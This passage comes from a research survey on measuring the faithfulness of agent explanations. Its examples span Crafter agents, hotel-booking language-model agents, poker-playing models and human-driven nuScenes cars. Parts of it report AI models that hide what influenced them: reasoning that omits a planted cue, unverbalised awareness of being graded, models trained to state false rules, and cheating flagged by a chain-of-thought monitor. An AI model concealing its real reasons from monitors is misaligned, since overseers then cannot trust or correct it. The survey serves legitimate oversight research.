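To separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the classifier, Kim and colleagues removed the most important input from each classifier and retrained the classifiers. For reoffending, this input was the number of previous crimes, which would still seem important from general knowledge. The score of the language model alone fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in the paper's table, or to 0.68 in its text, while claim checking scored 0.71. Most of the fall came from the reoffending data, and the score rose on diabetes. Three datasets are too few to estimate how large the effect usually is, but they show that a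 high score on familiar data may reflect knowledge of the task rather than of the classifier.

Crafter reduces this problem by including agents with different rewards. Mayne and colleagues instead subtract the accuracy the observer achieves without the explanation, and researchers could use both methods.

### Testing the measures themselves

A measure of faithfulness can itself be wrong, so researchers need a way to test it. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed *diagnosticity*, the probability that a measure ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

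Diagnosticity = P(the measure ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Suppose researchers have 100 pairs of explanations of a robot's behaviour and know which one in each pair is more faithful. If a measure ranks the more faithful one higher in 80 pairs, its diagnosticity is 0.8. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Ties count as failures, so a measure that gives equal scores to the explanations in nearly every pair may have a diagnosticity close to zero even if it never ranks the less faithful one higher.

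It is hard to find pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other. Chan and colleagues used explanations that score each word in a text by its importance to a classifier's decision. They assumed that scores from established explanation methods would nearly always be more faithful than random scores, and proved that if this assumption fails with probability less than ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

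They compared six measures. One of the best was *comprehensiveness*, which is how far the probability of the original decision falls when the most important words are deleted. Its diagnosticity for BERT, a widely used language model, was 77%. *Sufficiency*, which is how much of the probability remains when only the most important words are kept, scored 74%. The worst measure was whether deleting the single most important word reverses the decision. It scored 8%, because deleting one word rarely reverses the decision and so most pairs tied.

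However, random scores are easy to beat. Two of the methods that produced the better explanations work by removing or altering words, which may have favoured measures that also delete words.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) set a harder test by creating two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. They changed one version's information so that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other's so that London is. Both should answer no to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only to the first.

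None of the seven measures tested was significantly better than a coin toss in all eight combinations of four tasks and two models. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better in five. Simulatability scored especially low, between 0.005 and 0.077. In this version, the observer predicts the answer to the original question, and because both explanations imply "no", they nearly always tie. Asking about an altered question should separate them. For the second model, an observer who reads the London explanation would expect a yes to "Is London the capital of France?", while one who reads the Berlin explanation would expect a no. The low scores are therefore a reason to keep using simulation but to test explanations in new situations.

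Finer scoring also helped. One measure replaces the model's written reasoning with meaningless dots. On one task, its diagnosticity was 0.008 when it counted only whether the answer changed, but 0.824 when it used changes in the answer's probability. The researchers' changes didn't always work, though. On one of the four tasks, a check suggested that they had failed more often than not, so the results for that task are hard to interpret.

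More recent comparisons have found that different measures also give conflicting results. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to improve on one measure and checked whether their scores on others improved too. When they did this with four measures that damage or reword the model's reasoning, scores on the others improved in only 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. If the four measured the same property, improvements should carry over much more often. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a test with two models, one of which was more faithful by an independent criterion. Every measure showed a significant difference between them, but one ranked the less faithful model higher.

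Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the term "faithful" doesn't settle which situations to compare, what the model should do in each if the explanation is faithful, or how to combine the results. They prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

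The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests give different results for the vacuum with a low battery and a full bin. "It is going home because its battery is low" passes the sufficiency test, because a low battery alone would send it home. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because the full bin would send the robot home even if the battery were charged. An owner who wants to know whether to expect the robot home whenever its battery runs down needs the sufficiency test, while one who wants to stop it from going home now needs the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues recommend justifying the choice of test by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice in which a US bank must state its main reasons for refusing a loan.

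### Agents whose goals the experimenter set

The best way to check a measure is to test it on cases where the answer is already known. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers have to construct such cases. They can do this by training an agent to follow a rule or pursue a goal that they chose.

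In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. Each model saw ten facts about a case, but its rule used only one to four of them. In one example, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. The researchers trained some models to explain their real rule, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently state a false rule based on entirely different facts.

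An auditor, also a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Some auditors also saw the model's explanation, and others saw output from a tool that examines the model's internals. When the explanations were faithful, reading them worked at least as well as any of the tools. When they were false or missing, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several others did not reliably help. Without planted rules, the researchers could not have known which explanations were faithful, and might have credited a tool with information that the auditor could have obtained by asking the model.

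The Crafter agents provide weaker ground truth, because Kim and colleagues know what they rewarded but not exactly what each agent learned. Several of their scenarios concern when Pacifist attacks a monster, although attacking lowered its reward. An explanation that describes Pacifist as never attacking might match its reward and still be false.

Researchers could still use the three agents to test measures for goal explanations directly. They could find states in which Diamond Seeker and Item Hoarder take the same action, write a verified explanation for each agent, and then swap the explanations. A good measure should give each explanation a higher score for the agent it describes than for the other. The measure's diagnosticity would be the share of pairs in which it does so. The same test would work for policy graphs if researchers trained one cook mainly to serve soup and another mainly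 to fill pots.

A measure that passed might still fail on agents that acquired their goals differently. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a model with planted behaviour is. Researchers testing a measure should therefore plant the same goal by several training methods and check whether the measure ranks the explanations correctly each time.

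## Measuring explanations of language-model agents

An agent that runs on a large language model can state its goals and plans in words, whereas an observer has to guess the goal of a robot vacuum. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for under €120 a night. The agent searches a booking site, writes "The Alfama costs €105 and has the best reviews, so I'll take it", and books the room. But the stated reason may not be what determined the choice. The agent might always book whichever hotel comes first in the search results, and it could have written an equally sensible reason for any of them.

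An explanation of this agent can come from several places:

- *Written reasoning* is the text that the agent produces before it acts, often called its chain of thought.
- A *self-report* is what the agent says about its goals, preferences or actions when somebody asks it afterwards.
- A *trace explanation* is an account that another system writes from the execution trace, which is the log of the agent's actions, tool calls and observations.

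Reasoning that a language model writes before acting can influence the action, because the model produces text piece by piece and each new piece depends on everything before it. The model writes a self-report after the action it describes, so the report cannot have influenced that action. A trace explanation can contain only what the log recorded.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the action changes

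The most direct test of written reasoning is to stop the agent before it acts, edit what it wrote and let it continue. If someone changes "€105" to "€405" and the agent still books the Alfama, the price in its reasoning probably didn't matter. Agents that choose partly at random will sometimes switch hotels anyway, so the test needs a comparison:

Effect of the edit = P(different action | edited reasoning) − P(different action | same reasoning, run again)

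If the agent switches in 45% of runs after the edit and in 15% of runs without it, the effect is 30 percentage points.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that researchers have altered models' reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same when the second half of the reasoning is removed, the model didn't need that half. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the model was responding to something other than the meaning. Researchers have also altered the model itself, by making it unlearn the information in one reasoning step and checking whether its answer changed.

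When researchers edit a model's written reasoning to test whether it affects the model's actions, the result can depend on how much they edit. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test with pairs of task histories, in which a log file was locked in one history and unlocked in the other. When the small model Qwen3-8B had to act without writing any reasoning, it moved the unlocked file in 18 of 114 pairs and the locked file in 4, so the lock made little difference. The lock had a stronger effect when the model wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning that disagreed with the history, the action tended to follow the replacement. But when they edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one pair, presumably because the model followed the old conclusion and plan in the rest of the text. A researcher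 who had tried only the smaller edit might have concluded that the written reasoning had no effect on the action.

In another version, the history included a notice that the lock had changed. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly acted on the outdated information. In 17 pairs it moved the file that was now locked, and in 4 it moved the one that was now unlocked. Reasoning is more likely to be faithful on tasks like this, which the model can't do well without it.

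### From reasoning to decision to action

An agent can carry out its stated decision perfectly even if the decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested language models that played Texas Hold'em poker, measuring separately whether their decisions followed from their reasoning and whether their actions matched their decisions.

To check whether the agents' actions matched their decisions, Wang compared each action with the decision the agent had written on a separate line beforehand. The two conflicted in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a program to find the decision in ordinary prose, the apparent inconsistency rose to 26.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of this apparent unfaithfulness came from the program,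 which took the last phrase that sounded like a decision. It would therefore misread "I should raise, although against a tighter player it would be best to call" as a decision to call. The separate-line test is not very demanding either, since an agent that has just written "raise" only has to repeat it.

The agents also had to state their *equity* (roughly the chance of winning the pot), their *pot odds* (the price of staying in, as a share of the pot) and the rule they were following, so that their decisions could be compared with their reasoning. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167. By its own rule it should have raised, since its equity was above 0.217, but it called because the hand seemed marginal.

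Haiku made 653 decisions that differed from a reference calculation and came with a complete set of statements. In 37.8% of them it badly misestimated equity, in 33.4% it misapplied its own rule, and the other 28.8% were borderline. Misapplied rules made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors. In 99.5% of the 218 cases where Haiku misapplied its rule, the rule implied raising, so Haiku was almost always too cautious. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

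Wang concludes that hedging overrides the rule. This is plausible, but the 99.5% figure may exaggerate the effect. When staying in costs little, the rule nearly always implies raising, so the agent has few chances to play more boldly than the rule. Either way, someone who used Haiku's stated rule to predict its play would expect too many raises.

### Planting a cue

Editing the reasoning shows whether the text matters, but not whether it leaves something out. To test that, researchers plant a cue that might sway the agent and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

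Acknowledgement rate = runs in which the cue changed the action and the agent mentioned it / runs in which the cue changed the action

Suppose the agent books the Alfama in 40 of 200 searches, and in 100 of 200 when the site gives the Alfama a "Staff pick" badge. The badge probably caused about 60 of those 100 bookings. If the agent mentions the badge in its reasoning for 15 of the 60, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. Researchers can't tell exactly which 60 bookings the badge caused, so they have to estimate the rate. Wang cites an early study by Turpin and colleagues, in which models acted on such cues without mentioning them.

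OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports a broader set of tests. A second model, called the monitor, reads the agent's reasoning and answers a question about what the agent did. The question may be whether a planted cue influenced the answer, which steps the agent took on a problem with few valid solutions, or whether the output has a measurable property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score is:

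g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero because it never clears any.

When the monitor was given only the reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence required for monitoring and is sometimes almost empty. The gap mostly closed when both models produced long reasoning. It remained in a few tests, including one on health questions where the planted cue was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

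In the same health test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did. An agent's reasoning can therefore become less informative while its final answers become more informative, and a single score for "explanations" would hide this difference.

The monitor makes mistakes too. On impossible coding tasks, Sol sometimes mentioned in its reasoning a temporary hack that it later undid, and the monitor wrongly counted this as cheating. This lowered Sol's score even though its reasoning was accurate.

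### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two properties of a model's written reasoning, because nobody can yet read the model's internal computation as a chain of reasoning and compare the two. *Legibility* is whether the user can follow the written reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output. A language model rates each property from 0 to 4, and the paper reports the average as a percentage of the maximum.

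Suppose the hotel agent writes "The Alfama is €105 and refundable. The Baixa is €98 but not refundable. So the Alfama." This would score 4 for both coverage and legibility. "Checked the options. Alfama." is perfectly legible but has little coverage. Full reasoning in Portuguese for an English-speaking user would score 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility.

The researchers checked the rater by deliberately damaging good reasoning. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility to between 0% and 50%, and deleting important steps lowered coverage. They then rated five models from 2025 on hard problems in subjects such as science and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage. Qwen3 235B scored lowest on both, at 97.3% and 95.3%.

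These figures cover only problems that were hard for the models and that they solved. Emmons and colleagues excluded easy problems because a model may not need to reason in writing to solve them, so its text could be a rationalisation. They excluded unsolved problems to keep the effects of confusion out of the scores. Both choices are sensible for their purpose. But booking a hotel is easy, and users most want an explanation when something has gone wrong, so the scores provide little information about the cases that matter most to them. High coverage doesn't establish faithfulness either. A complete argument for the Alfama would score 4 even if the agent had just picked the top search result.

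Newer models may also differ. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 reasoned about being graded at significant rates and that this was "not always verbalized". The model's reasoning text was also somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) mentions that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than past ones, but this doesn't measure the coverage of their reasoning.

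### Agents that audit their own reasoning

An agent could also check its reasoning before acting on it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, published such a method, called SAVER, in April. The model works through the following steps:

1. It writes four lines of reasoning in different styles. One might begin with its assumptions, for example, and another with the evidence.
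2. It keeps two that are of good quality and differ in structure, since similar lines of reasoning tend to share the same mistakes.
3. It audits each one for missing assumptions, invalid preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisations.
4. It rewrites only the faulty steps, then audits again, for up to ten rounds.
5. It acts on the better of the two.

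In one example, the question was how many seats an arena has. One line of reasoning guessed 3,700 from a plausible range of 3,500 to 4,000, and the audit flagged this as an unjustified inference. The repaired version took the number from a sentence in a source.

The main measure is the share of reasoning steps that lack support:

Unfaithful step rate = steps with a support score below 0.5 / all steps

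The support score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the question, the earlier steps and the available evidence justify a step. These are results for a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents:

| Method | Unfaithful steps | Reasoning with no violations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 27.4% | 24.9% | 38.3% |
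| Debate between several agents | 23.9% | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| SAVER without repairs | 37.6% | 33.7% | 44.0% |
| SAVER | 9.1% | 81.4% | 43.7% |

The repairs cut unfaithful steps by three quarters, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Some answers may have gone from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. But if most stayed the same, the faulty steps did not determine them, and the repairs improved the text more than the decisions.

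Yuan and colleagues also scored every method with the same audit procedure that SAVER uses to make its repairs. SAVER was bound to do well, because it edits its reasoning until the audit finds nothing wrong or it runs out of rounds. Ratings from people, or from an auditor that SAVER had never used, would be a fairer test. "Faithful" also has a different meaning here, because the audit checks whether the evidence justifies a step, not whether the step influenced the action. For example, "The Alfama is refundable" could be fully supported and play no part in the agent's choice. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this influence when they verified claims in Crafter by running the agent in altered situations.

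### What agents say about their preferences

Researchers can check an agent's account of its preferences by watching it make many similar choices. They first ask the agent how much weight it gives to each feature of a hotel. Then they show it hundreds of pairs of hotels, A and B, and find the weights that best fit its choices:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ w_i × (x_i for A − x_i for B)

Here x_i is how good a hotel is on feature i, from 0 for the worst on offer to 1 for the best, and w_i is the weight of that feature. After rescaling both sets of weights to add up to 100%, the researchers can compare them:

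Mismatch = ½ × Σ |stated weight − inferred weight|

An agent that favours the top search result without saying so might produce these figures:

| Feature | Stated weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50% | 20% |
| Reviews | 30% | 30% |
| Location | 20% | 10% |
| First in the search results | 0% | 40% |

The mismatch is half of 30 + 0 + 10 + 40, or 40%. A perfect self-report would score zero. The result depends on the researchers having included search position. If they had left it out, and the site tended to list well-reviewed hotels first, the formula would have given its weight to the reviews instead. Researchers can reduce this problem by shuffling the features so that they vary independently.

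A close match could also be a lucky guess, since price matters to most people. A stricter test would be to train the agent to have unusual weights, such as a strong preference for hotels with short names, and see whether it reports them. Zhong and colleagues took a similar approach in *Pando* by planting hidden rules.

Asking the same question many times tests consistency, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1's ratings of how it feels about its circumstances were mildly positive and highly consistent across repeated interviews. But the concern the model expressed most often was that its self-reports might be invalid because its positive answers might only be a result of its training. If so, repeated interviews would keep producing the same trained answer.

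An agent's reports of its actions are easier to verify. If the agent says it has booked a refundable room, the log should contain a confirmation. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for the explanations that language models give of themselves, including their written reasoning. The paper argues that language models violate all three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind such tests.

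Their first objection is that outputs vary between runs. Suppose the agent books the Alfama 70% of the time and the Baixa 30%, regardless of its stated reasoning. A researcher who runs it once, makes an irrelevant edit and runs it again will see a different booking 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and may wrongly conclude that the edit mattered.

They also point out that tiny changes in wording, sometimes just removing a comma, can alter a model's output. So when a researcher edits a fact and the model's behaviour changes, the cause may be the new wording rather than the new fact.

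The last of the three is about tests that delete part of the input. A model may still call a review positive after every positive word is deleted, because it relies on general knowledge instead. It may also refuse to answer because the damaged text looks odd.

More runs would solve much of the first problem. With 100 runs before the edit and 100 after, the difference between the two booking rates has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a real shift of 20 points would usually be detectable. OpenAI already leaves out cue tests in which fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect. To account for sensitivity to wording, researchers can add a control edit that rephrases the text without changing its meaning, and subtract its effect. They can also change the price instead of deleting it, so that the text still looks natural, though Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that artificial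 examples can contain hidden patterns of their own.

They concede that a deletion test can still be informative. If an explanation attributes the answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them, this counts against the explanation.

A deeper objection is that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations can't be real introspection. Mayne and colleagues partly answer this with their finding that a model's own explanations have an advantage over other models' explanations, which suggests that self-explanations are more than generic guesses. But this advantage doesn't require introspection, since a model's explanations may share the habits and biases of its decisions.

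Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking a model to explain itself can change what it decides. Researchers can avoid this by asking only after the agent has acted, or by testing the agent with the instructions it will have in real use.

They propose judging explanations by *actionability*, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they still need a way to tell which explanations are faithful. Their objections are strong against tests that rely on a single run and have no controls, but much weaker against tests that measure normal variation and allow for it.

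### Explanations from the log

Another approach is to ignore what the agent might have been thinking and explain what it did with the information it had. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a system for this, published in September. It turns a log into an explanation in several steps:

1. It separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
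2. It splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check individually. For the hotel, these would include a price under €120 and free cancellation.
3. At each step of the log, a language model proposes whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as met, and whether anything in the log so far supports that. It has to point to the relevant entries.
4. An ordinary program discards any proposal that lacks a valid pointer, and gives each requirement a label.
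5. A language model writes the explanation from the resulting report, without adding anything from outside it.

These are the labels, with examples for the free cancellation requirement:

| Label | Acts as if met | Agent's own text supports it | Tool output supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully grounded | yes | yes | yes | Notes the free cancellation on the hotel's page, then books |
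| Self grounded | yes | yes | no | Writes "cancellation is free", which no page confirms, then books |
| Externally grounded | yes | no | yes | Books without comment after seeing the page |
| Genuine gap | no | no | no | Has found nothing yet and keeps looking |
| Ungrounded | yes | no | no | Books with nothing about cancellation in the log |
| Missed internal evidence | no | yes | no | Has written that cancellation is free, but keeps looking |
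| Missed external evidence | no | no | yes | The page shows free cancellation, but the agent keeps looking |
| Missed recognition | no | yes | yes | Has seen and noted the free cancellation, but keeps looking |

Vineis and colleagues count the last four as mismatches between behaviour and evidence. This helps find unsupported actions, but they also count an agent's unconfirmed statements as evidence. If the agent made up the free cancellation, the label would be "self grounded", which is not a mismatch, so a user should look at those cases too. If an agent drifts from its assigned goal and stops working on a requirement, the label may remain "genuine gap", which is also not a mismatch. An agent that keeps looking after it has found the answer may just be double-checking.

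To score the reports, a human annotator built a reference version for each of 32 logs of agents answering questions with tools such as web search. The score, which the researchers call NFI, is:

NFI = requirement entries that the report gets right / requirement entries in the human's version, both summed over all steps

They compared their system with a single prompt that asked the same language model to fill in the same kind of report:

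| Agent | Their system | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (alternates between reasoning and tool use) | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act (plans, acts and reflects in a loop) | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL (logs from an existing dataset) | 0.644 | 0.046 |

Both methods had the same logs and requirements, so the gap comes from how they divided the work. With a single prompt, the model has to track every requirement through the whole log, find the supporting entries and assign the labels all at once. The other system processes one step at a time and uses a program for the parts that need no judgement.

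The scoring is also very strict, which widens the gap. An entry counts as wrong if any part is wrong, even if the model got the status right but cited the wrong piece of evidence. If each entry had six parts and errors were independent, a method that got 97% of the parts right would score about 0.83, and one that got 62% right would score about 0.06. Real errors are probably not independent, because 74% of the single-prompt reports scored zero, which suggests the model was making the same mistakes throughout.

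The finished explanations differed less than the reports did. When the same narrator worked from the single-prompt reports, people judged 87% of its explanations to be at least partly faithful to the log, compared with 100% for the full system. The difference in content was larger, with people judging that 48% of those explanations covered the essential information, compared with 94% for the full system. Explanations that a model wrote directly from the log, without a report, were the least accurate, and people judged 46% of them unfaithful. This direct method also failed to produce any explanation for 99 of the full set of 548 logs, even with 20 attempts each. Some of the logs were too long for the model's input limit.

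Even a perfect trace explanation would establish only what the agent did and what information it had. A log can show that the agent booked the Alfama after seeing that it was refundable, but not that it did so *because* it was refundable. To test that, someone would have to remove the free cancellation from the page and run the agent again.

### Language models as judges

Comparing explanations with long logs is slow, so Vineis and colleagues also had a language model, Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor, rate the explanations. They first checked its ratings against a person's on 86 explanations. The table gives weighted κ (kappa), which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

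| Quality | Positive ratings, person | Positive ratings, judge | Weighted κ | Bad explanations the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the log | 81% | 60% | 0.63 | 14 of 16 |
| Covers the essentials | 71% | 87% | 0.28 | 9 of 25 |
| Clear and well written | 81% | 86% | 0.52 | 7 of 16 |
| Good overall | 62% | 80% | 0.41 | 11 of 33 |

The judge was best at faithfulness, although it didn't see the log that the person used and instead compared each explanation with the full system's report. The researchers take this as evidence that their report can stand in for the log. However, the judge accepted only about 60% of the 86 explanations, and of the 34 or so it rejected, only 14 were bad by the person's standard. Most of the roughly 20 others were based on single-prompt reports, which may have differed from the full system's report without misrepresenting the log.

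The judge's ratings of the other qualities were too high, especially for the weakest explanations. The person and the judge both rated 23 explanations that a model wrote directly from the log. The person rated 22% of them good overall, while the judge rated 83% good. Such inflated ratings can hide real differences between methods. On the four-point scale for covering the essentials, the full system's explanations scored 0.85 points higher than the direct ones in the human ratings, but only 0.07 points higher in the judge's ratings of a larger set.

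Simple agreement rates would not have revealed the problem. The person and the judge agreed on 94% to 97% of the full system's explanations, but nearly all of those explanations were good, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the person about as often. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should therefore test it on many bad explanations, including fluent ones, and report how many of them it catches and how many good explanations it rejects.

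## Finding behaviour that conflicts with the stated objectives

An observer can use intention scores to audit an agent by defining its stated objective as one desire and the violation of that objective as another. Suppose a manufacturer says that its vacuum heads for the charger whenever the battery is low. For both desires, S_d would contain every state with a low battery. Driving towards the charger or docking would fulfil the first desire, and any other action would fulfil the second.

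In each of these states, the chances of obeying and violating at the next step add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. With a commitment threshold of 0.5, the observer always attributes at least one of the two intentions when the battery is low. If neither ever appears, the battery never ran low, and the log provides no evidence that the robot obeys. With only the first desire, a robot would score zero both if its battery never ran low and if it ignored every warning.

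A low score for the objective can have four main causes:

| Cause | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues something else | It stays to finish the room | Another desire has a high intention value in the same states |
| The agent is incompetent | It sets off and gets lost | It could get home, but no goal predicts its actions well |
| Its surroundings block it | Somebody has shut the door | Even the best actions would rarely get it home |
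| The description is bad | The discretiser counts 20% charge as low, but the robot is built to return at 15% | A better description or corrected data removes the conflict |

Only the first of these is a conflict of goals, although the second may be just as dangerous.

### The driving study

Montese and colleagues tried this kind of audit on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds, with a frame every half second. They used 830 scenes. Montese's earlier master's thesis, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2024), reports that, of the rest, 150 had no labels, 15 lacked data from the car's internal systems, and 5 gave the wrong position for the car.

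Eleven predicates describe each frame. Five cover the car's speed, its steering, its position relative to its lane, its progress along the lane and its direction at the next intersection. The other six record whether there is a stop area, crosswalk, traffic light, pedestrian, two-wheeler or other object in front.

The researchers wrote nine safe desires: keeping to a lane, turning left or right, changing lane to the left or right, and slowing down or stopping for traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians at crosswalks and pedestrians elsewhere. They also wrote four unsafe ones:

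- accelerating at high speed with a two-wheeler ahead
- failing to brake for pedestrians at medium or high speed
- accelerating towards pedestrians at low speed
- failing to brake or stop near a stop sign.

These are the main results with a commitment threshold of 0.5:

| Desire | Attributed (interpretability) | Fulfilled (reliability) |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
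| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The first three rows also show how often safe and unsafe intentions coincide. The combined list offers an intention whenever either of the separate lists does, so the overlap is:

Both = 75.4% + 6.2% − 75.7% = 5.9%

That is about 95% of the time the car had an unsafe intention (5.9 / 6.2). The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be between about 93% and 97%.

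The overlap is so large because one action can fulfil both a safe desire and an unsafe one, as when a driver in the correct lane goes straight past a stop sign. An auditor who looked only at the safe desires would count this as a success. Each violation therefore needs its own score, which is best compared with that of the safe desire for the same situation.

### Did the drivers ignore stop signs?

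The results for stop signs look alarming because, taken literally, they mean that ignoring the signs was more common than obeying them. In daytime scenes, Montese and colleagues could attribute an intention to slow down or stop in 2.6% of frames, and an intention to ignore the sign in 3.6%. The fulfilment rates were 83.6% and 90.1%, respectively.

The definitions probably exaggerate the problem, because they judge every half-second separately. If a driver approaches a stop sign at a steady speed, brakes a second later, stops completely, checks the road and pulls away, the first second counts as ignoring the sign. Pulling away might also count, if the stop area is still in front of the car. Both intention values can be high in the same state, because going straight for one frame fulfils one desire and braking in the next fulfils the other.

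In her thesis, Montese found that cars moving near a stop sign slowed down or stopped in only 45.2% of frames. She suggested that drivers were making "rolling stops", in which they slow down and look but never fully stop. Some of them probably were, but a count of frames can't be used to distinguish a rolling stop from a lawful one that started late. A better test would be whether the car crossed the stop line without its speed ever reaching zero, which would require a predicate that records whether the car has stopped.

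The overall rate of unsafe intentions also depends heavily on how unsafe desires are defined. The thesis and the later study used the same 830 scenes but different lists of unsafe desires. The thesis reports rates from zero to 1.4% across its six discretisers, while the later study reports 6.2%. The thesis list included setting off too soon from a stop sign but not driving past one, which alone accounts for 3.2% in the later study. An auditor can compare two agents' unsafe rates only if the desires and the discretiser are the same.

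### People were driving the cars

Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) write in *nuScenes Revisited*, an account of how the dataset was made, that expert drivers drove the cars "non-autonomously". The study therefore measured how people drove, although Montese and colleagues describe the car as an autonomous vehicle and it carried the sensors of one. The results are not evidence for or against the safety of any self-driving system.

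The method still works, since it needs only a log, and the results could serve as a baseline. Calculating the same scores for a self-driving car on the same routes would show whether it ignored stop signs more or less often than the experts did. Researchers could also ask the human drivers to say aloud what they are about to do and compare this with the attributed intention, a check that most machines don't allow.

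However, the rates don't describe ordinary driving. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) picked the 1,000 scenes in *nuScenes* by hand from 15 hours of driving, looking for interesting features such as busy intersections, construction sites, jaywalkers and "incorrect behavior". Scenes chosen this way could contain many more dangerous moments than a normal journey.

### No stop-sign intentions at night

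Neither of the two stop-sign intentions ever appeared at night. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's vision system may have missed the signs, that people may have mislabelled them, or that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs. The thesis recommends that developers check whether the car can detect stop signs in poor light.

The night scenes must contain practically no moments when a car drives near a mapped stop sign with no traffic light around. The two desires cover every action that a moving car can take near a stop sign, as in the example of the vacuum with a low battery, so at least one of the intentions would have appeared at such a moment. The car's vision can't explain their absence, because a person was driving and the stop-sign predicate comes from a map that is the same by day and by night.

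Location is the most likely explanation. The dataset split in *PreSight* (2024) implies that at least 66 of its 99 night scenes are from Singapore, whereas Caesar and colleagues report that Singapore supplies only 45% of the full dataset. Plotting the night routes on the map and checking them for stop signs could settle the question.

Other zeros in the thesis show why an auditor needs to know how often a situation arose. A desire to give way at yield signs scored zero, which Montese traced to the maps: they contain only three yield signs, and the car never came near any of them. In rain, she found no attributed intention to brake for pedestrians at a crosswalk when driving at medium or high speed, and took this as a sign of caution. The result could mean that drivers never approached pedestrians that fast in the rain, or that they did and failed to brake. Checking the matching unsafe desire,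 which has the same states but the opposite actions, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Traffic lights, a missing line and a sudden stop

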